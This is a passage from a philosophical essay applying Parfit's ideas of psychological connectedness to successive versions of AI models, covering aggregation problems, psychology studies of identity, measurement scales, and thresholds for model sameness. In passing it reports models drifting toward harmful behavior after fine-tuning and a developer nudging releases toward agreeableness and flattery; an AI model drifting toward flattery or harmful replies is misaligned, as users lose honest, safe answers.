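Any weighted average of the scores in the last table gives a ranking without circles, but Morreau's third condition excludes averages. It uses the order of two successors in each respect but not the size of the gap between them. Kroedel and Huber show why the gap matters in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*. Suppose Alice, a philosopher, has published one book and 40 articles. Brenda has 40 articles and no book, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. Brenda's record seems closer to Alice's. If Alice and Brenda had only two articles each, Charlotte's would seem closer. In both cases Charlotte matches Alice on books and Brenda matches Alice on articles, so a rule that uses only the order has to give the same answer both times. A rule that uses the numbers and counts a book as, say, ten articles gives the right answer in each case.

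Morreau anticipated that someone might use numbers instead of orderings, and argued that this fails if each respect has an interval scale. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. When only two successors are compared, changing the unit and zero can turn their scores into any other two scores in the same order, so the numbers carry no more information than the order does. The yes-or-no test of values gave a simple example of this effect, since moving the zero reversed the order of A and B.

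Morreau thought interval scales suitable for similarity because, unlike mass or heat, it can "neither accumulate nor be entirely absent". Connectedness can accumulate, since connections add up, and it can be entirely absent, since none are left at the far end of the Combined Spectrum. The share of values that a successor has kept therefore has a real zero and a real maximum, even if a particular test puts the zero in the wrong place. This is a good reason to think that Morreau's theorem does not rule out measuring connectedness with a single number, even if it does so for similarity in general.

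However, measures with real zeros still don't determine how much values should count relative to skills. The economist Amartya Sen found a similar problem in voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that measuring how strongly each person prefers something does not avoid Arrow's result unless one can also compare those strengths between people. For models, one would need to know how large a loss of skill equals a given loss of values.

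The encyclopedia also describes a solution that uses grades. A successor could get one of a few grades in each respect, such as "all kept", "mostly kept", "half kept" or "lost", and its overall grade would be the median. This satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions, provided the grades mean the same thing in every respect. But a successor that mostly kept its knowledge and skills and lost its values entirely would get "mostly kept" overall, which is a poor summary.

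Morreau has a second argument, which does not depend on the theorem. Suppose a man who resembles you gains a little weight and so becomes less like you. Morreau finds it hard to believe that any fact settles, even roughly, how much closer to your temperature he would have to be to make up for this. Kroedel and Huber reply that the question is only vague. If the man is much hotter than you and gains one kilogram, he would need to cool "only a little" to make up for it, and if he gains a hundred, he would need to cool "vastly". Some amounts of cooling are clearly too small or too large, and the doubtful ones lie in between, as with the number of hairs a man needs not to be bald.

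For models, Kroedel and Huber's reply seems more convincing. Losing one obscure fact about chemistry clearly matters less than ceasing to be honest, and a slight change in politeness clearly matters less than forgetting how to program. Judgments like these limit the importances to a range, and some comparisons hold across that whole range. If values count for between 0.6 and 0.8, A's total is between 0.74 and 0.82 and B's is between 0.66 and 0.72, so A is definitely closer. If the range is 0.4 to 0.7, neither is definitely closer.

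One could also stipulate the importances. Morreau allows this for some things. If mechanics rebuild the car in which the actor James Dean crashed, using some of its original parts, car enthusiasts and their lawyers can decide how many original parts make it the same car. But Morreau thinks that whether someone in the future is you cannot depend on such a decision. Parfit could partly agree, since he thought that questions about identity sometimes have no answer and that identity isn't what matters. But he thought connectedness does matter. If a convict deserves less punishment because he is only weakly connected to the man who committed the crime, then stipulated importances would help decide how long he spends in prison.

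### How psychologists put a number on it

In 2009, the psychologist Hal Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues asked people how similar and connected they felt to themselves in ten years. People answered by picking one of seven pairs of circles, which ranged from separate to almost coinciding. Those who chose more overlap were more willing to wait for a larger reward in a laboratory task, and they had more savings even after the researchers allowed for age and education. They also chose more of the same adjectives to describe their present and future selves, so the single judgment seems to reflect something like a count of shared traits.

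Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky asked people to consider the characteristics that made them who they were, such as personality, beliefs, values and goals, and to rate how much they would stay the same in the future, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). In a 2011 paper, they also tried to change how connected people felt to their future selves. Some graduating students read that leaving college changes a person's identity a great deal, and others read that identity stays much the same. Those who read about great change were less patient when choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later.

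Neither scale has a clear unit. The step from the second pair of circles to the third may not be as large as the step from the fifth to the sixth, and a rating of 40 may not mean half as much connectedness as a rating of 80. Both scales also measure how connected people feel to their future selves, and people can be wrong about how they will change.

In a 2014 paper, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied which mental features people think matter most to who someone is. Across five experiments, participants judged imaginary changes to a person's mind. In one experiment, a patient lost a single faculty after a brain transplant, such as the ability to recognize objects, the memories of his own life or his moral conscience. In another, a pill altered one mental trait. Participants thought that changes to moral traits affected who someone was more than any other mental change. Memories, especially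 emotional and autobiographical ones, mattered a fair amount, and perception mattered little.

A year later, Strohminger and Nichols studied real changes by asking relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or ALS (a disease that mainly affects movement) how far the patient still seemed to be the same person. The relatives reported the most change with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behavior, and the least with ALS. Moral decline was the main predictor of a perceived change of identity, and memory loss had no measurable effect. This differs from the 2014 result, in which memory had some effect, and goes against Locke's emphasis on memory.

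### Whether such judgments could supply the importances

In principle, researchers could estimate the importances from people's choices. They would describe pairs of successors like A and B, ask which is more connected to the old model, and find the importances that best reproduce the answers. Someone who judged A and B equally connected would be giving values an importance of 4/7. If people judge models as they judge patients, they would give values more importance than that and judge A closer to the old model. Parfit would probably have agreed, since he preferred amnesia to acquiring an obnoxious character.

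But averaging the judgments into one number would hide how much people differ. A programmer and a person who uses a model for company could each give consistent answers that imply quite different importances. In the graduation experiment, reading a short text changed how connected people felt to their future selves, so a short text could probably also change how connected they think two models are. People may also judge models differently from patients. Moral traits may weigh so heavily in judgments of people because friends and family depend on those traits, whereas many users depend on a model mainly for its skills.

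Even if everyone agreed about what resembles what, that would not show that things have an overall similarity of their own. Morreau points out that people are bound to agree often because they sort things into categories in much the same way, which is a fact about human psychology. Goodman similarly thought that laboratory scales of color and pitch create a standard of similarity rather than record one, and that they govern ordinary judgments at least as much as ordinary judgments govern them. A scale of connectedness fitted to survey answers could work the same way. It would be useful and repeatable, but the importance it gave each measure would be a convention based on those answers.

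### A list of numbers

The alternative is to report the scores separately, for example that a successor descends from the old model and has kept 0.9 of its values, 0.7 of its knowledge and 0.5 of its skills. This avoids having to decide how important each one is. It is also closer to what Parfit's patient would know before an operation in the Combined Spectrum, since the patient would know which connections would hold as well as how many.

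Even with a list of separate measures, if one successor has kept more than another in every respect, it is more connected to the original, however the respects are weighted. Morreau thinks such cases are too rare to support theories that need an overall ranking, but connectedness may not need one. Different moral claims could depend on different measures. The punishment someone deserves for an old crime might depend on how much of his character remains, while his ability to testify about it depends on his memories. Similarly, a hospital deciding whether to retest a new version of a model would look at its skills, and a user who misses the old version would look at its manner.

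Each entry in the list is itself a total, so the list does not entirely avoid the problem. A score of 0.9 for values combines honesty, harmlessness, willingness to accept correction and many other traits, and someone had to decide how much each one counts. Such a total can hide large losses, as in Kaplan's results, where two of them hardly moved an average of seven dimensions. One could split the entries further, down to individual questions, where the successor either gives the old answer or does not. That would leave almost nothing to weigh within each entry, but a comparison of two successors would have thousands of entries, and neither successor would be ahead on all of them.

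## Whether a number can say how much connectedness is enough

A figure for connectedness can be vague in what it measures, how much of that there is, and how much is enough. With height, for example, someone first has to decide what to measure, such as that patients stand barefoot and that hair doesn't count. A doctor can then measure a patient at exactly 183 centimeters, but that measurement alone doesn't determine whether the patient is tall.

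To measure how much a successor model has kept of its predecessor, researchers must choose the test questions and decide how much values count relative to skills. They can then make the measurement about as precise as they like by asking more questions. More questions won't settle how to count connections, for example whether knowing that Paris is the capital of France is one belief or five. Even if everyone agreed on the counting and found that a successor had kept exactly 61% of its predecessor's connections, they could still disagree about whether 61% is enough for the two to be strongly connected.

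### Parfit's rule

Parfit conceded that, because connectedness has degrees, we "cannot plausibly define precisely what counts as enough". But he claimed that there is enough if the number of direct connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. For example, if nearly everyone has at least 4,000 direct connections to the day before, then 2,000 are enough.

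Strictly, Parfit's rule gives an amount of connectedness that is enough but leaves smaller amounts open, because he wrote "if" and not "only if". He thought a single connection was plainly too few, but the rule gives no answer for numbers between one and 2,000. This gap fits his admission that a precise definition would be implausible.

In a note, Parfit added that connections can be counted in many ways and that some should count for more than others. He gave extra weight to distinctive connections, which differ from person to person. All English speakers share a vast number of memories of how to speak English, and these memories do little to tie any one speaker to her own past. Parfit would therefore give little weight to a successor's knowledge of common facts, even if the successor certainly inherited it, whereas the retention rate counts that knowledge in full.

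Parfit's rule also relies on a natural interval, the day, and on the normal amount of connectedness in human lives over a day, which nobody chose. To apply the rule to models, we would need a substitute for each.

### Looking for a normal amount

For models, the step from one release to the next is the obvious substitute for a day. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) measures these steps for models of 7 to 8 billion weights. It counts only changes too large to be explained by variation between runs of the same model. A minor Llama update reliably changed the results on 21% of the questions, and a new generation of Qwen changed 28%. Testing each question only once missed 42% of these changes.

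Applying Parfit's threshold of half the normal amount to models can let an unrelated model count as connected enough. In Sheng and Lu's figures for MMLU-Pro, five updates kept 71% to 75% of the old model's right answers, so the threshold would be about 36%. But Qwen3 got about 44% of all the questions right, and an unrelated model with the same score would match about 44% of the old model's right answers by chance, which is enough to pass. Parfit's rule avoids this problem for people because a stranger has none of your memories of yesterday.

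The causal requirement would exclude the unrelated model, but not a descendant that had lost everything distinctive and kept only what any model of its ability knows. To exclude that descendant, we could treat 44% as zero. That decision alone would raise the threshold from 36% to about 58%, which is halfway between 44% and 71%.

Releases are also a poor unit because companies choose when to make them. Qiao and colleagues found that the steps between releases were broadly similar in size across model families from 2024 to 2026, but a company that released a model every week would have much smaller steps. Kaplan points out that providers also update models without changing their names. In one study Kaplan cites, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. If every company replaced its models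 with barely related ones, weak connectedness would become normal, and half of that weak connectedness would count as enough. Parfit's norm also depends on actual people, but companies don't decide how fast people forget.

A second possible baseline is a model's distance from itself. An earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also cited by Kaplan, found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Self-distance is the distance we would measure if the model had not changed, so it helps to interpret small distances, but it is far too strict as a threshold for connectedness. Hardly any update would leave a model within its own variation between runs. Similarly, few people would count as strongly connected to themselves last week if they could differ from that earlier self only as much as they vary within an hour.

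Unrelated models could mark the other end of the scale. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models surveys that psychologists use to study people's beliefs about the world. On average, a model disagreed with itself 13% of the time and with the other models 22% of the time. With both ends, we can place a successor between them:

connectedness = (d_other − d) / (d_other − d_self)

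Connectedness is (22 − d) / (22 − 13), where d is the percentage of cases in which the successor disagrees with the old model. The formula gives 1 if the successor disagrees with the old model as often as the old model disagrees with itself (13%), and 0 if it disagrees as often as an unrelated model does (22%). If d is 16, connectedness is 0.67.

This scale works badly for models that answer inconsistently. Self-disagreement in the study ranged from 5% to 21%. If the model at 21% disagreed with other models 22% of the time, the whole scale from 1 to 0 would cover a single percentage point. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds that different models' replies are quite similar when compared by embeddings but much less similar when compared by the words they share.

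Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that their eight models are not independent samples because they share training data and methods, so the models at the far end aren't strangers in the way two people can be. They also gave one of the surveys to Llama 3.1 70B before and after Meta trained it to be an assistant. The assistant version rated the world clearly less good, less safe and less alive than the earlier version did. On those three scales, this direct descendant scored close to the average of the eight models, which all came from other companies.

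The disagreement between unrelated models, which sets the far end of the scale, may also change. In the 32-model study, newer models tended to be closer to models from other families. If disagreement between unrelated models fell from 22% to 17%, the successor with 16% disagreement would have a connectedness of 0.25 instead of 0.67, although neither it nor its predecessor had changed.

One could defend this drop by citing Parfit's note, since a feature that every model shares is no longer distinctive. But if a woman's neighbors all learned the stories of her childhood by heart, her own memories would connect her to the child she was as much as before. It seems better to fix the comparison group at some date, such as the old model's release, so that later models can't change the result, though someone still has to choose the date and the group.

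### "Half as connected"

We can say that one successor is half as connected as another only if we measure connectedness on the right kind of scale. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

- **Ordinal scales** give only an order. Diamond scores 10 on the Mohs scale of hardness and corundum scores 9, but diamond is several times harder. Any other numbers in the same order would do as well.
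- **Interval scales** also let us compare differences. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50.
- **Ratio scales** have a fixed zero, and only the unit is arbitrary. Four meters is twice two meters, and it is still twice as long in feet.

"Half as connected" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which requires more than a fixed zero. Suppose an old model always refuses a certain kind of request, and its possible successors refuse it less often. The table shows each successor's distance from the old model by three measures of output, as a share of the largest possible distance.

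| How often the successor refuses | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance (its square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three measures rank the successors in the same order, are zero for one that behaves like the old model, and reach their maximum for one that never refuses. But a successor that refuses half the time is 50% of the way to the maximum by total variation, 31% by the divergence and 56% by its square root. The measures reach half their maximum at refusal rates of 50%, about 29% and about 58%, respectively.

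One reason physicists prefer length to its square is that lengths add when rods are laid end to end. A similar argument favors total variation. It equals the share of refusals lost, and the refusals lost on one batch of requests add to those lost on the next. Counting lost connections, as Parfit's rule does, has the same advantage, but the losses can be added only after someone has decided what counts as one connection.

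Scores from AI judges have a weaker claim to be ratio scales. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a judge's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) lists the judge's assessments on separate criteria, w holds their importance, b is an offset and g is any strictly increasing function. If a new version of the judge changes only b, every score moves up or down and the order stays the same. If it changes w, the order can change too.

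A new judge that shifted every score by the same amount would still rank successors correctly, but some scores could cross a fixed threshold. If strong connectedness required a score of 0.70 and the new judge scored everything 0.05 lower, a successor at 0.72 would drop to 0.67 and fail. Researchers who want to keep a threshold therefore have to keep the same judge or rescore the old cases.

### Thresholds and chains

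Even with a perfect scale and an agreed threshold for strong connectedness, the size of each update doesn't determine whether the first and last models in a long line are strongly connected. That also depends on the directions of the updates. Suppose a developer makes twenty updates, each moving the model a distance of 1, and that models count as strongly connected if they are at most 5 apart. If every update goes in the same direction, the first and last models are 20 apart, so they are not strongly connected. If the updates are all at right angles, the two models are √20, or about 4.47, apart, so they are.

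The first and last models are therefore strongly connected in the second case but far from strongly connected in the first. In both cases, neighboring models are only 1 apart, so continuity holds. Someone who knew only that each update was small could not tell the two cases apart.

A slight common direction is enough to separate them. If the cosine between any two updates is c, the distance D between the ends after n updates of length 1 is given by

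D² = n + n(n − 1)c

For twenty updates, the squared distance between the first and last models is 20 + 380c. At c = 0.1, the distance is 7.6. It passes the threshold of 5 once c exceeds 0.013, where the angle between updates is still within one degree of a right angle. A developer who pushes every release slightly toward the same goal, such as being more agreeable, could therefore produce a model that is not strongly connected to the first, though each release looks like a minor change.

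Parfit accepted that continuity can survive the loss of connectedness. He imagined people who reproduce by dividing, like amoebas, with Eve the first and Quinquagesima the fiftieth. Overlapping memories and intentions link each person to the two she divides into, so Quinquagesima is continuous with Eve. But Quinquagesima retains nothing distinctive of Eve, only general abilities such as speaking and swimming.

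Continuity between models is also easy to create by saving more versions during training. If the threshold is 5, a single retraining that moves a model by 8 breaks the chain. If the developer had saved a version halfway, at a distance of 4 from both the old model and the new one, the chain would be unbroken, although the training and the final model would be exactly the same. Training consists of a huge number of tiny adjustments, so a developer who saved a version after each one could make almost any descendant continuous with its ancestor, however different the two had become.

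Parfit's rule fixes the interval at a day, so cutting a person's day into minutes would make each link stronger but wouldn't help her meet the standard. A rule for models would need a fixed interval too, perhaps a month of calendar time or a set amount of computation. Either would stop developers from meeting the standard just by saving more versions, but a month may contain no training or a complete overhaul of the model.

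### Is sameness of models a convention?

When engineers ask how much change to a model is too much, they often treat this as asking whether it is still the same model. They speak of updating or replacing a model, and European law requires the "identification and traceability" of certain AI systems. Glukhov (2026), in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, argues that nothing in a trained model settles whether it has been updated or replaced.

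Glukhov considers three candidates for what makes two models the same. Behavior fails because researchers can test only finitely many inputs, so tests can show that two models differ but not that they are the same. Internal structure fails because reordering neurons or rotating representations gives different weights for the same function. The training process fails because someone still has to say when two training runs count as producing the same system.

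Glukhov still lets people call two models the same, as long as they state an equivalence relation, a rule that sorts models into groups whose members count as the same. Someone who relies on behavior has to say which inputs matter and how much difference to tolerate. Someone who relies on weights has to provide what Glukhov calls a gauge fix, a rule for choosing one representative among all the sets of weights that compute the same function, such as listing each layer's neurons in order of size. A quantized copy can then count as the same model by behavior but not by weights.

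The argument about behavior proves less than Glukhov claims. No finite test can establish that two networks compute the same function, but this limits only what testers can know. The networks still either compute the same function or don't, and for some small networks an exact test exists. But such strict sameness is of little use for judging successors. Nearly every fine-tune changes the function somewhere, so nearly every successor would count as a different model, and the more interesting question would be how much it differs.

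Glukhov recommends tolerances for comparing behavior, but an equivalence relation has to be transitive. Being within a tolerance isn't transitive, and neither is strong connectedness. In the straight chain of updates, a tolerance of 5 would make model 5 the same model as both model 0 and model 10, but models 0 and 10 would be different models. Thomas Reid raised this objection to Locke's theory in the eighteenth century. In his example, an old general remembers his first campaign as an officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging.

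There are two ways to turn a tolerance into an equivalence relation, and both have a drawback. One is to count models as the same if a chain of small steps joins them. The first and last models in the straight chain then count as the same, though they are 20 apart. The other is to divide the scale into bands. If models that refuse 80% to 90% of harmful requests form one band and those that refuse more form another, models at 81% and 89% count as the same but models at 89% and 91% do not.

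The best reply to Glukhov is that some conventions are better than others. Ignoring the order of neurons is a choice, but a convention that counted the order would be pointless, because no use of the finished network depends on it. Sometimes there is also an obvious gap in the data where a line can be drawn. On Thakur and Khoury's lineage test, Llama 2's descendants scored at least 0.336 and the other released models at most 0.0004. Any line between those scores sorts the models into the same two groups, so the grouping isn't a convention, even though the line's exact position is.

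Changes in disposition may leave no gap that could serve as a natural boundary. As the share of harmful training answers rose, Kaplan's Qwen model drifted steadily with its reasoning switched off, but with reasoning on it hardly drifted until the share reached 90%. The same weights therefore show a natural boundary only when reasoning is on.

Even if sameness is a convention and the data show no natural gap, one threshold can suit a purpose better than another. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioral shift as a change larger than a threshold that depends on the measure and the application, and uses 10 percentage points as an example. A hospital could reasonably choose a stricter threshold than a company that makes a chatbot for games, because errors in a hospital do more harm. Glukhov could accept most of this reply, since Glukhov asks people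 to state their criteria and allows that different contexts call for different ones.

### What a stipulated line would settle

Parfit considered drawing a line somewhere in the Combined Spectrum, so that the resulting person would count as the original up to a certain case and as someone else from the next case on. He thought this harmless as a way of speaking and described it as a "tidy-minded" version of his own view. But he denied that such a line could have any rational or moral significance in itself. Since neighboring cases hardly differ, it would be irrational to regard one as about as good as ordinary survival and the next as about as bad as death.

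The same holds for models. If a developer stipulates that a successor is strongly connected to its predecessor when it keeps at least 60% of the connections, then successors at 59.9% and 60.1% get different labels. But someone who cares about what the old model was like has almost equal reason to be satisfied with each.

Parfit wanted concern to follow the degree of connectedness. He argued that it can be rational to care less about pain in forty years than about pain tomorrow, because one will be less connected to the person who feels it. This argument does not require a line between strong and weak connectedness. But he admitted that his revised theory would have to explain when someone discounts the distant future too steeply, which again raises a question about how much is enough.

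Parfit also denied that the degree of connectedness alone determines the value of a relation. He thought it "too crude" to say that half the ordinary connectedness would be about half as good as ordinary survival. If hypnosis removed a man's laziness, untidiness, nicotine addiction, fear of flying and all memories of a wretched life, he would be much less connected to his earlier self but might be delighted. A developer might be equally pleased with a successor model that had lost its predecessor's tendency to flatter, even though the loss lowers connectedness.

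The threshold for strong connectedness does, however, affect continuity, which Parfit thought matters as well as connectedness. Continuity requires an unbroken chain of strong connections, and where we put the threshold determines which chains are unbroken. This hardly matters for people, whose connections from one day to the next are nearly always far above half the normal number. But a major retraining can easily leave a model near the threshold, and then whether it is continuous with the earlier model seems to depend on an arbitrary choice.

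Parfit could answer that in such a case, asking whether continuity holds is as empty as asking "Will that be me?". A developer could then report how strong each link in the chain is instead of whether the model is continuous with the original. For example, the developer could report that a model is twelve updates from the original and that its weakest link kept 57% of the connections. Readers would learn more from this than from the word "continuous", and nobody would need to decide whether 57% is enough.

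Thresholds are still useful for decisions with only two outcomes. A hospital either retests a new version or doesn't, and staff can use a threshold of a few points of lost accuracy to decide. The cost of testing and the harm from errors justify the threshold. Parfit likewise let speakers decide, case by case, when their connections to the past have weakened enough to say "an earlier self" instead of "I".

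If we give up the line, the choice of scale matters more. Suppose a man committed an assault at a time when he struck everyone who insulted him, and decades later he strikes half the people who do. Suppose too, unrealistically, that this disposition is all that connects him with his earlier self, and that a court reduces his twenty-year sentence in proportion to the connectedness he has lost. He would serve 10 years if the court measured the loss by total variation, nearly 14 if it used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and less than 9 if it used the square root of that divergence.
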